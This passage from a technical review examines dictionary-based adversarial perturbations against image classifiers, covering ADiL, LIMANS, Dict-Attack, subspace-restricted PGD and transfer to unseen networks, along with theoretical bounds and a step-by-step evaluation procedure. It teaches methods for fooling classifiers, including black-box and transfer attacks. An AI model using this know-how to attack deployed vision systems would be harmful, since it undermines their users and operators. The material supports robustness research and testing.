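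The reported trend must come from something this argument leaves out. ADiL finds stationary points, which may be far from the minimum, and the fooling rate is measured on images not used to learn the atoms. A high $\lambda_1$ may force the training images to share a few atoms, so that each atom learns from many images and works better on new ones. But the trend may be weaker than it sounds, because Frecon and colleagues describe both changes in one sentence, and lowering $\lambda_2$ could explain most of it. Their plot labels only 12 of the 16 settings, none of them with $\lambda_2 = 1$, and they give no table of values or repeated runs. To learn what $\lambda_1$ does, a tester should vary it alone, with several random starts.

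The preferred $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also depend on image size. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per pixel has a squared $L_2$ norm 49 times as large. To keep the penalties comparable, a tester should start by dividing $\lambda_2$ by 49 and $\lambda_1$ by 7.

### How many atoms?

In their June 2021 slides, Frecon and colleagues give the success rates of attacks on an undefended LeNet for five dictionary sizes. They don't state how many images they used, but every rate matches a whole number out of 128. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated on that assumption:

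| Atoms | Success rate | Images out of 128 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.78% | 33 | 19–34% |
| 5 | 56.25% | 72 | 48–65% |
| 10 | 60.15% | 77 | 52–68% |
| 15 | 46.09% | 59 | 38–55% |
| 20 | 57.81% | 74 | 49–66% |

Two atoms are clearly too few, but the table gives little evidence about which larger number is best. A chi-squared test of the four larger dictionaries together gives a p-value of about 0.11, so they could easily have the same true success rate. Testing only the drop in success rate from 10 to 15 atoms would give a p-value of about 0.02, but that is the most extreme of the six possible comparisons among the four.

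There is also good reason to doubt that 15 atoms are worse than 10. A 15-atom dictionary can contain any 10 atoms and leave the other five unused, so the best one does at least as well on the training objective as the best 10-atom dictionary. If the drop is real, it probably comes from a poor random start or from atoms that overfit the training images. The Wilson intervals account only for the choice of test images, so they don't cover either cause.

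The slides also don't give the perturbation sizes for these success rates. A dictionary could score higher simply because its perturbations were larger. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between success rates near 55% with 80% power takes about 1,550 images per dictionary, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. Attacking the same images with each dictionary and comparing the results image by image usually requires fewer images.

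### A lower bound on the fooling rate

Theory can suggest how many atoms to try. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert bound from below the fooling rate that the best attack confined to a given subspace can reach. They consider a two-class classifier and attack the images on one side of its boundary. With $m$ again for the margin and $g$ for its gradient, the bound depends on two quantities:

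- the first-order distance to the boundary, $m(x)/\|g(x)\|_2$, which they call the margin
- the alignment $\|Pg(x)\|_2/\|g(x)\|_2$, where $P$ again projects onto the span of the atoms

They call a subspace $(\alpha, \delta)$-viable if the alignment is at least $\alpha$ for all but a share $\delta$ of the images. They also assume that the gradient is at least $\beta$ long for all but a share $\gamma$ of the images, and that it is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$. For any $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon \le \alpha\beta/L$, they prove that

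$$\text{fooling rate} \ \ge\ \Pr\!\Big(\frac{m(x)}{\|g(x)\|_2} \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\Big) - \delta - \gamma$$

The proof uses one step of length $\varepsilon$ along $-Pg$. To first order, the step lowers the margin by at least $\alpha\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Curvature can reduce this decrease by at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$, which is no more than half of $\alpha\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ under the condition on $\varepsilon$. The margin therefore falls by at least $\alpha\varepsilon\|g\|_2/2$, and the label flips if this amount is at least as large as the original margin.

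For example, suppose the alignment is at least 0.5 for 90% of the images, no gradients are too short, and the budget is 1. If 80% of the images are within 0.25 of the boundary, some attack in the subspace fools the classifier on at least 70% of all the images.

For a linear classifier, the factor of one half disappears. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. If the scores are convex functions of the image and no image has an alignment above $\alpha$, the fooling rate can't exceed the share of images within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Choosing better codes then can't make up for a badly aligned dictionary.

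The number of atoms enters through the alignment. Take the top $M$ eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the unit-length gradients as atoms, and let $s_M$ be the sum of their eigenvalues. Then the alignment is at least $\alpha$ for a share of at least

$$\frac{s_M - \alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

of the images. This has the same form as the theorem of Kamath and colleagues for a single direction. If the three largest eigenvalues were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the guaranteed share for $\alpha = 0.4$ would be 17% with one atom, 29% with two and 35% with three. A tester can plot $s_M$ against $M$ and stop where the curve flattens.

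Even random atoms can work if the budget is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, the data are normally distributed in 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear through the origin. With a random subspace of 100 dimensions and a budget of 10 (a tenth of a typical data point's length), the fooling rate is about 68%.

For a trained network, the bound is better used as a prediction than as a guarantee. The proofs that networks meet its conditions cover random or nearly random hidden weights, not fully trained ones. The theory also doesn't account for the limits on pixel values. Dohmatob and colleagues ran PGD in random subspaces against a LeNet trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights, and the fooling rates stayed above their predicted curves. But they drew those curves assuming a constant gradient, because this worked in their experiments, so the agreement supports the linear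 approximation more than the theorem.

### PGD confined to random subspaces

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the effect of dimension on a larger scale. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 72.84% accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they chose a new random subset of the 150,528 pixel values and let PGD change only those. They tested 8 subset sizes and 8 budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 16 PGD steps per attack. They also ran finer 32-by-32 grids on two smaller networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10.

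For an $L_p$ budget $\varepsilon$ with $p > 1$, they found that the success rate depends almost entirely on one number,

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{M}{n}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

where $M$ is the number of pixel values the attack may change and $n$ the total. Under $L_2$ this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{M/n}$, the scaling that Fawzi and colleagues had derived for the shortest perturbation. Under $L_\infty$ it is $\varepsilon M/n$. An attack restricted to 1% of the pixel values therefore needs 10 times the $L_2$ budget, or 100 times the $L_\infty$ budget, to succeed as often as an unrestricted one.

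For a linear classifier, restricting the perturbation to a random 1% of the pixels weakens it more under $L_\infty$ than under $L_2$. Under $L_\infty$, every available pixel moves by $\varepsilon$, so the score shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of those pixels' weights, which is about 1% of the sum over all pixels. Under $L_2$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the available weights, which is about 10% of the full length.

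The rule does not hold for $L_1$. The best $L_1$ attack on a linear classifier puts its whole budget on the most influential pixel value, so the effect of a restriction depends only on the largest weight it leaves available. In the $L_1$ experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate fell at the highest budgets. A larger budget can't lower the success rate of an optimal attack, so PGD probably failed to find the best perturbations.

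Godfrey and colleagues also observe that success drops significantly only when the attack is limited to less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold depends on the budgets they tested. By their formula, an $L_\infty$ attack on a tenth of the pixel values succeeds only as often as an attack on all of them with a tenth of the budget, so it does well only if the original budget was far larger than a full attack needs. Their success rates also include images that the network misclassified before the attack, so the rate is about 27% even with no perturbation.

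The $L_\infty$ rule doesn't apply to most dictionaries, because its derivation requires each direction to change a single pixel value, and most atoms change many.

PGD's step size also needs checking when the number of atoms changes. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes were too small for the perturbation to reach its budget, which makes an attack look weaker than it is. With $T$ steps, they used $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ for $L_2$. For $L_\infty$, they divided this by a factor that grows slowly with the dimension and reaches 4.36 for a full ImageNet image.

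### Low rank in a single perturbation

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. They reason that the shortest perturbation under a linear approximation is a combination of the class scores' gradients, as is every PGD gradient. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each lies in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, while the input image has 150,528.

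This space is specific to one image. The gradients of the scores change from image to image, and even between the steps of one attack, so it doesn't follow that a small dictionary can work for many images.

Their measurements use "rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and compare its singular values before and after PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on 1,000 images. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset. Perturbations can each be low-rank in this sense without sharing a small subspace. For instance, every horizontal stripe has rank one, but stripes in 224 different rows span 224 dimensions.

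Liu and colleagues also rebuilt Carlini-Wagner perturbations from the largest 20% of their singular values. The median $L_2$ norm was 2.44, close to the original 2.27. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping singular values always reduces a matrix's norm. The increase implies a further step, such as rescaling, that they don't describe. They also don't report how many of the rebuilt perturbations still fooled the classifier. A 224×224 matrix rebuilt from 20% of its singular values has rank 45 and still has about 18,000 free parameters, compared with 50,176 for the full matrix.

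The practical results are more convincing. Black-box attacks estimate a direction by adding random vectors to the image and querying the classifier. Liu and colleagues draw those vectors from a smaller space in three steps:

1. They compute gradients for about 9,000 auxiliary images on a separate network, DenseNet-121, and use attribution maps to pick out the parts that matter most to its predictions.
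2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these gradients.
3. During the attack, they draw short random vectors and use the autoencoder's decoder to turn them into full-size search directions.

The table shows the median $L_2$ norm for two attacks that see only the predicted label, HopSkipJump and Sign-Opt, with 100 images per network:

| Attack | Images and network | Original attack | With the decoder |
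|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HopSkipJump | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Sign-Opt | ImageNet, vision transformer | 5.57 | 1.71 |

On CUB-200, the modified HopSkipJump needed fewer than 1,000 queries to fool the network on a third of the images with perturbations of $L_2$ norm at most 2, while the original needed about 10,000.

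The decoder is not linear, however, so its outputs are not weighted sums of fixed atoms. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with 9,024 principal components of the gradients, which do form a dictionary, the attack did about as well as the original attack, which used no subspace. This result is evidence against large linear dictionaries built from another network's gradients, but it is not a fair test of small ones. With about as many components as images, principal component analysis filtered out very little of the gradients' noise. The ablation also lacks a low-frequency cosine baseline, which would show whether the decoder helps for any reason beyond producing smooth patterns.

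### Visibility

None of these results measures how visible the perturbation is to a person. An $L_2$ norm of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image can mean a change of 4.6 levels (out of 255) to every pixel value, or of 29 levels to every value in a 5×5 patch. The patch is much easier to notice, so perturbations built from localised atoms are more likely to be noticed than those built from spread-out atoms at the same $L_2$ norm. Reporting the $L_\infty$ norm as well will show the difference.

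Smooth and high-frequency atoms can look different even when they have the same $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. For example, brightening every pixel by 4.6 levels gives the same norms as alternating +4.6 and −4.6 in a checkerboard. A viewer may miss the uniform brightening without the original beside it. The checkerboard blends into grey from far enough away, but looks like grain on a clear sky when someone enlarges the image. Busy texture hides it better. Any claim that a perturbation is invisible should therefore state the viewing distance and display size.

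The structural similarity index, SSIM, captures part of this. It compares small windows of the two images by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

For pixels between 0 and 1, the usual constants are $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$. Identical windows score 1. For a window with a mean of 0.5, the two patterns score as follows (the textured window has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is uncorrelated with the checkerboard):

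| Window | Even brightening | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.999 | 0.734 |
| Textured | 0.999 | 0.996 |

SSIM is sensitive to grain on flat areas but barely responds to a faint tint, so it favours smooth atoms. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a pretrained network and adds up the differences between their internal features, using weights derived from people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means more similar images. Because an adversarial perturbation is designed to disturb a network's features, LPIPS may register a disturbance that no person would see. A tester should report both measures along with $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, and show examples at their normal size without amplifying the perturbation. Any claim that people can't see the change must be supported by a test with people.

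A sparse code doesn't help to hide a perturbation. If the atoms are orthonormal, one atom with weight 1 gives the same $L_2$ norm as ten with weight 0.316 each, but its $\lambda_1$ penalty is less than a third as large. If that atom is a small bright patch, the penalty favors the more conspicuous perturbation. The $\lambda_2$ penalty limits only the $L_2$ norm, so it is the same for a patch and a faint haze of equal norm.

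### Choosing the settings on a validation set

The following procedure keeps the choice of atoms separate from the size of the perturbation, which the published comparisons mix together.

1. Split the images into a training set for the atoms, a validation set for the settings and a test set. In the last two, keep only images that the classifier labels correctly, and aim for at least 1,500 in each.
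2. Set the budget before comparing dictionaries. Build some perturbations of increasing size, look at them at the intended display size, and fix a limit in $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ together with a minimum SSIM.
3. Learn dictionaries of, say, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 atoms at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, rescaled for the image size. Measure the alignment $\|Pg\|_2/\|g\|_2$ on the validation images, and do the same for equal numbers of cosine and random atoms. Drop any size at which the learned atoms align no better than the cosines.
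4. For the remaining sizes, vary one penalty at a time by factors of ten, with at least three random starts for each setting. If most codes are zero, lower $\lambda_1$.
5. For each validation image, multiply the final code by a range of factors, clip each result to the pixel range, and record the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A single pair of penalties makes some perturbations needlessly large and others too small, and this rescaling corrects much of that.
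6. Plot the fooling rate against the size of the clipped perturbation for every setting. At the chosen budget, pick the smallest dictionary whose fooling rate is within the sampling error of the best, counting the variation between random starts as part of that error.
7. Run the chosen setting once on the test set with the same rescaling. Report the number of images, the fooling rate with its interval, and the median and 95th percentile of each size and visibility measure, since an average can hide a few glaring failures.

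## Sparse-coding the image or its feature maps instead of the perturbation

A dictionary can also describe the image rather than the perturbation, as in classical signal processing. An attacker then looks for a small change to the pixels that causes a large change in the image's code. Here $a$ is the code of an image, so that $x \approx Da$, and $v$ is the code of a perturbation.

### How a small change swaps the active atom

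Take images with two pixels and the unit-length atoms $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.96,\ 0.28)$, whose inner product is 0.96. Suppose the code may use only one atom. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom with the larger inner product with the image and uses that inner product as its weight. A classifier then computes the score $a_1 - a_2$ from the code and predicts the class from its sign:

| Image | $d_1^\top x$ | $d_2^\top x$ | Code | Score |
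|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.09) | 0.7000 | 0.6972 | (0.700, 0) | 0.70 |
| (0.70, 0.11) | 0.7000 | 0.7028 | (0, 0.703) | −0.70 |

Brightening the second pixel by 0.02 changes which atom is active and flips the label. The code changes by 0.99, about 50 times as much as the image. The solver worked correctly in both cases, since each code reconstructs its image with an error of about 0.09.

A small change to the image can swap the atoms because they overlap. For the first image, the shortest such change has length 0.01, but it would have length 0.43 if the second atom were $(0,\ 1)$. Replacing the one-atom limit with an $L_1$ penalty would make the code change gradually, though the code could still change by up to five times as much as the image.

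The usual measure of overlap is the mutual coherence, the largest inner product between two different atoms of unit length:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i\neq j} |d_i^\top d_j|$$

It is 0 for orthonormal atoms, 1 if two atoms are identical, and 0.96 in the example.

### What low coherence guarantees

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, derive a guarantee from the coherence. They assume that each clean image is exactly $Da$ for a sparse $a$, and that a linear classifier with weights $w$ computes a score from the code that is at least $m$ away from zero. If the solver finds the sparsest code within $\varepsilon$ of the perturbed image, no perturbation of $L_2$ norm up to $\varepsilon$ can flip the label as long as the number of non-zero weights in $a$ is below

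$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu(D)}\left[1 - \Big(\frac{2\|w\|_2\,\varepsilon}{m}\Big)^2\right]\right)$$

With $\|w\|_2 = m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the clean code can use at most four atoms if the coherence is 0.1, but only one if it is 0.3.

Real images don't have exactly sparse codes, and this affects how large a change is needed to switch the active atom. The first image in the example is 0.09 away from its one-atom reconstruction, $(0.7,\ 0)$. Switching the reconstruction's active atom would take a change of length 0.099, ten times the length needed for the image itself.

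Romano and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the code inside a network. An ordinary layer with ReLU activations amounts to one soft-thresholding step, and they replaced it with several steps towards the solution of the $L_1$ problem. The replacement was more robust to FGSM on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they acknowledge that the guarantees don't fully apply to these networks. FGSM takes only one gradient step, so the result doesn't show how robust either version is to PGD.

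### How attacks on networks change the code

Most image classifiers never compute a sparse code, so a jump in the code need not affect them. Weitzner and Giryes (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks And Sparse Representations*, still argue for a connection, suggesting that a network's vulnerability comes partly from the dictionary that describes its data. Since images and networks trained on the same data share that dictionary, this could help explain why some perturbations work on many of them.

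They first attacked LISTA (the learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), a network that only does sparse coding and whose layers imitate gradient steps followed by soft-thresholding. They generated signals with 250 entries, each combining 50 atoms from a random dictionary of 500, and trained a 16-layer LISTA to recover the codes. They then used PGD to search for small changes to the signals that made the recovered codes as wrong as possible. The $L_2$ budget was 0.3 according to the main text but 0.5 according to one passage in the supplement. A typical signal has a norm of about 7.

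On 1,000 test signals, PGD caused a larger error in the codes than random noise of the same norm. The same perturbations also did more damage than noise to two classical solvers that are not neural networks:

- Orthogonal matching pursuit was more sensitive to PGD than to noise when it could keep adding atoms until the reconstruction error was small enough. When it had to stop at 50 atoms, the difference disappeared (p = 0.58).
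- The $L_1$ solver was more sensitive to PGD than to noise at both penalties tested. Lowering the penalty, which allows denser codes, made it more sensitive to both and widened the gap between them.

Much of the damage therefore comes from extra atoms entering the code, and a strict limit on the number of atoms keeps many of the extra ones out.

Weitzner and Giryes name low coherence as a key condition for reliable sparse coding, but they don't report the coherence of their dictionaries. A random dictionary of the same size, with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, has a coherence of roughly 0.28. At that value, the formula of Romano and colleagues covers signals built from at most two atoms, even without noise, far fewer than the 50 used here. No dictionary of this size can have a coherence below 0.045, which would raise the limit only to 11. Coherence measures only the most similar pair of atoms,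 so it gives a very pessimistic bound and can't predict the errors in this experiment.

For real images, they trained a WideResNet-28, a common network in robustness tests, on CIFAR-10. Independently of the classifier, they learned a dictionary of 64 small filters, each of which can appear anywhere in the image. They attacked the classifier on one randomly chosen image with PGD and AutoAttack and computed the code of the attacked image. Both attacks changed the code much more than noise of the same size did, especially for weights that had been close to zero.

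Weitzner and Giryes ran a wider test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They measured how strongly each PGD perturbation overlapped with each atom and added up the results for every atom. Some atoms overlapped with the perturbations much more than others, and the spread was wider than for random noise. When they replaced the learned atoms with random ones, the spread was narrower than for noise. They found a similar pattern for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the overlap reached 1.2 on their scale for PGD and about 0.45 for noise.

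They also examined the 60 atoms that overlapped most with the perturbations. They drew 30 of these at random, computed the singular values of their matrix, and repeated this 50 times. A very small singular value means that some combination of the atoms almost cancels out, so a large change in the code barely changes the image. Combinations of the top atoms came closer to cancelling out than combinations of randomly chosen atoms or of the 60 that overlapped least.

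This is good evidence that PGD favours particular atoms, but it doesn't show why. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, but the learned atoms and the PGD perturbations probably don't. Any perturbation with the right mix of frequencies might therefore overlap with some learned atoms more than noise does, whether or not it fools the classifier. The comparison with random atoms doesn't rule this out, because those atoms have no preferred frequencies either. A better control would keep the amplitude of every frequency in each PGD perturbation and randomise only the phases.

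### An attack computed from the image's dictionary

Weitzner and Giryes also worked in the other direction and built an attack from the dictionary, which they call Dict-Attack. It looks for the largest change in the code that keeps the change in the image within a budget:

$$\max_a\ \|a\|_2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|Da\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

They give the solution as $e = \varepsilon u$, where $u$ is the left singular vector of $D$ with the smallest singular value. For the two-atom dictionary, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+\mu} = 1.4$ and $\sqrt{1-\mu} = 0.2$. The weak direction is $(-0.14,\ 0.99)$, and moving the image by 0.02 along it requires a change of 0.1 in the code. This is nearly the same change that swapped the atoms in the example.

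With more atoms than pixels, the problem as written has no maximum, because some non-zero codes leave the image unchanged however large they grow. The singular-vector solution still makes sense if each perturbation is paired with the smallest code that produces it. For a random dictionary with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.41, so the code of the Dict-Attack perturbation has about 2.4 times the norm of the perturbation itself. For random noise, the two norms are about equal.

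Dict-Attack produces one perturbation for all signals and needs no access to the network. On the synthetic data, it caused a larger average error than PGD in two separately trained LISTA networks. PGD perturbations computed on one of these networks caused about 20% less error on the other, while Dict-Attack caused similar error in both. It also caused more error than the transferred PGD perturbations in the two classical solvers.

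The comparison may have favoured Dict-Attack. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so starting from the clean signal it could move at most 0.4. If the budget was 0.5, only Dict-Attack could use all of it. Squared error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size, so this alone could give Dict-Attack an advantage of about 56%. With a budget of 0.3, Dict-Attack would not have this advantage, because PGD could also use the full budget.

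To attack classifiers, Weitzner and Giryes trained a linear classifier with weights $w_k$ for each class $k$ on the sparse codes of images. For an image of class $c$, they chose the rival class $t$ with the closest score and solved

$$\max_a\ a^\top(w_t - w_c) \quad\text{with}\quad \|Da\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation $Da$ depends only on the two classes, so ten classes require 90 perturbations, all computed in advance. These perturbations were then added to images to measure the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on MNIST and the WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. Neither network was used to compute the perturbations.

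At equal $L_2$ budgets, Dict-Attack lowered accuracy more than random noise and more than universal perturbations computed on the same linear classifier. However, it had more perturbations to choose from than the strongest universal baseline, which used ten, one per target class. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, and Weitzner and Giryes say the attack is weaker than the state of the art. On CIFAR-10, they adjusted the dictionary while training the linear classifier, so the labels also influenced the dictionary's atoms.

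These results show that a linear classifier on sparse codes can serve as the substitute model in an attack on a network. Sparsity may not be why the attack works, since a linear classifier trained directly on pixels might also produce perturbations more effective than noise. Running the same attack with a pixel-based classifier would test this.

### Coding the first layer's feature maps

An attacker can also apply a dictionary to the feature maps from the network's first layer. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Jahangir and Shafait (2023), in *Sparse adversarial image generation using dictionary learning*, use K-SVD to learn a dictionary from these maps for the images they want to attack. They argue that earlier sparse attacks limit the number of changed pixels but neglect how visible the whole change is, which they measure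 by the $L_2$ norm of the change.

In the abstract, they claim a high success rate and a low $L_2$ norm compared with state-of-the-art methods. The abstract contains no figures, named baselines, or explanation of how the sparse reconstruction becomes a perturbation.

That step matters because K-SVD only tries to reproduce its input, and a perfect reconstruction of the feature maps would leave the prediction unchanged. Something else has to push the image towards a wrong label. The attack must also translate changed feature maps back into pixels. Before its activation function, a convolutional layer computes $h = Wx + b$, so the pixel change $e$ that comes closest to a desired change $\Delta h$ solves

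$$\min_e\ \|We - \Delta h\|_2^2$$

A layer with 64 filters at full resolution computes 64 numbers for each pixel's three colour values, so most changes to its feature maps don't correspond to any image. A faithful test of an attack that changes feature maps would therefore measure success on the final image, after clipping, rather than on the altered maps.

### How this differs from a dictionary of perturbations

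| Method | What the dictionary represents | Classifier's role in learning the dictionary | What the dictionary can help explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADiL (Frecon and colleagues) | Perturbations | The whole network, through the gradients of its loss | Which patterns fool this classifier |
| K-SVD attack (Jahangir and Shafait) | First-layer feature maps | The first layer supplies the data | Which first-layer patterns make up the attacked images |
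| Dict-Attack (Weitzner and Giryes) | Images | None, apart from a separate linear classifier on CIFAR-10 | Whether weak directions come from the data |

Another difference is that ADiL penalises large codes, while Dict-Attack searches for large weights on image-dictionary atoms that almost cancel out, so its perturbation usually has a dense code. A single atom from an image dictionary, such as an edge or a patch of colour, may not change the label when added to an image.

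A perturbation dictionary is more direct for testing one classifier, because its atoms come from attacks on that classifier, but an image dictionary is more useful for studying where the classifier's weakness comes from. If Weitzner and Giryes are right, ADiL's atoms should lie mostly in directions where a dictionary learned from the same images has small singular values. A tester could measure how much the atoms overlap with those directions, again using an untrained network as a control.

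## Using a dictionary on classifiers it was not learned on

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a transfer attack requires no details of the target classifier, such as its architecture, parameters or training data. To test a dictionary this way, a tester learns the atoms on a different classifier, the source, and also uses the source to compute a code for each new image. The tester then gives the perturbed, clipped images to the target and counts how many labels change.

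### Transferring the image or only the dictionary

The tester could also keep the source's atoms but compute new codes on the target. This requires the target's gradients or many queries, so it is no longer a transfer attack. The test shows whether the atoms suit the target, which they can even when the transfer attack fails.

Let the source be the four-pixel classifier from the first section, whose margin has the gradient $(-2, -1, 1, 2)$. Suppose that the target's margin has the gradient $(-2, 1, -1, 2)$ and that both margins are 0.18 for the same image. With the top-bottom and left-right atoms, the results are:

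| Code | Computed on | Source margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, 0) | Source | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0.08) | Target | 0.10 | −0.06 |

The dictionary contains a perturbation that fools the target, but the source's gradients lead the attacker to a different one.

The linear model from the section on gradients shows what this mistake costs. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the margin gradients of the source and the target, $m_t$ the target's margin, and $P$ the projection onto the span of the atoms. The best direction for the source is $-Pg_s$. Moving along it, the image reaches the target's boundary after a distance of

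$$\frac{m_t}{\|Pg_t\|_2\,\cos\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $Pg_s$ and $Pg_t$. A code computed on the target would need only $m_t/\|Pg_t\|_2$. In the example $\cos\theta = 0.6$, so the transferred perturbation has to be 1.67 times as long. If the angle is 90° or more, no perturbation in this direction works, however long it is.

In this example, the source's label flips at an $L_2$ norm of 0.057, but the target's flips only at 0.095, so a perturbation that stops at the source's boundary does not transfer. Saving the smallest successful code is good practice on a single classifier, but it would make transfer look worse than it is. The tester should instead scale every perturbation up to the full budget.

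Running a few other combinations on the same images and at the same budget helps to interpret a transfer rate:

| Atoms | Codes computed on | What the target's fooling rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on the source | Source | Transfer |
| Cosines | Source | Transfer without any learning of atoms |
| Learned on the source | Target | How well the source's atoms suit the target |
| Learned on the target | Target | What the method achieves with full access |

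All of these tests should use images that both classifiers label correctly. The tester should also state whether the transfer rate is a share of all images or only of those on which the attack fooled the source. If an attack fools the source on 60 of 100 images and the target on 45 of those 60, the rate is 45% by the first measure and 75% by the second. A weak attack can score well on the second measure by succeeding only on easy images.

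### Why a small dictionary might transfer better

Patracone and colleagues designed LIMANS, a linear model of the adversarial noise space, around a trade-off between specific and universal attacks. Specific attacks work well on the classifier they were computed on but transfer poorly to others, while universal attacks succeed less often.

LIMANS builds each perturbation $Dv$ the same way ADiL does, but both of its training algorithms use stochastic gradients, like SADiL, instead of ADiL's full gradient and line search. The experiments cover ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10.

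It may seem odd that restricting an attack could make it transfer better. Suppose that the margin gradients of the source and the target are

$$g_s = c + n_s, \qquad g_t = c + n_t$$

where $c$ is a component they share, and $n_s$ and $n_t$ are private to each classifier. Let all three be at right angles, with $c$ of length 3 and the private parts of length 4. A unit step against the full source gradient lowers the source's margin by 5 and the target's by only $9/5 = 1.8$, because most of the step goes into $n_s$, which has no effect on the target. A dictionary whose only atom points along $c$ lowers both margins by 3. The attack is weaker on the source and stronger on the target.

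Adding atoms lets the attack follow $n_s$ again. If learned atoms mostly capture shared components, the fooling rate on the source classifier should keep rising with the number of atoms, while the transfer rate should rise at first and then level off or fall. Plotting both rates against the number of atoms would test this explanation.

However, ADiL's objective does not favour $c$ over $n_s$, because it depends only on how well attacks work on the source. An atom that exploits a quirk of the source would be effective if the quirk affected most images, but it would transfer badly. An attacker can discourage such atoms by learning the dictionary on several source classifiers at once and summing their losses. The target must then be a classifier that was not used to learn the dictionary.

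In the 2022 paper on ADiL, Frecon and colleagues claim "great transferability on different deep network architectures", and Patracone and colleagues claim "significant ability in transferability" for LIMANS. Neither abstract supports the claim with a fooling rate, which would mean little without the perturbation budget and a baseline.

Universal perturbations are a demanding baseline because they work without computing a code for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one on VGG-19 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 out of 255, and its fooling rate was above 53% on every other ImageNet network they tested. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computes universal perturbations without using any images, and the one built on GoogLeNet fooled each tested network on at least 40.17% of the ImageNet validation set. A dictionary attack takes more work per image, so its transfer should be considered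 good only if it clearly beats both at the same budget.

Kuvshinova and colleagues also report strong transfer for their sparse singular vectors, especially to ResNets. Their perturbations can change a pixel by its full range, so their transfer rates are not a fair baseline for faint perturbations.

### Choosing one perturbation instead of mixing several

An attacker can avoid computing weights altogether by preparing a small set of finished perturbations and using whichever works best on the image. Patracone, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint*, learn the members of such a set jointly. With $K$ perturbations $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and a loss $\ell$ that is high when the attack fails, the goal can be written as

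$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_K}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{k}\ \ell(x_i + u_k) \quad\text{with}\quad \|u_k\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } k$$

Because of the inner minimum, only the best perturbation for each image counts. Different perturbations can therefore suit different images, and duplicating a good one adds nothing. In dictionary terms, every code has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

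Mixing atoms can fool the classifier on images where selecting a single atom fails. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.2, and each unit of weight on either of two orthonormal atoms lowers that margin by 2. Either atom alone, at a weight of 0.08, leaves the margin at 0.04. Using both at a weight of 0.057 each gives the same $L_2$ norm of 0.08 and lowers the margin to −0.03.

Selecting a perturbation is much easier on an unknown target than optimizing dictionary weights. To choose among ten perturbations, the attacker submits ten images and needs only the predicted labels. Estimating a gradient for the weights of an eight-atom dictionary takes nine queries per step and requires probabilities. An attacker who can't query the target even ten times has to choose using the source classifier, which is subject to the errors described above.

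A large set of perturbations can also look effective by chance. If each of ten random perturbations fooled the target on 10% of images, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 65% of images. The right control is therefore a set of $K$ random or cosine perturbations with the same budget and number of attempts.

### A guarantee for new images

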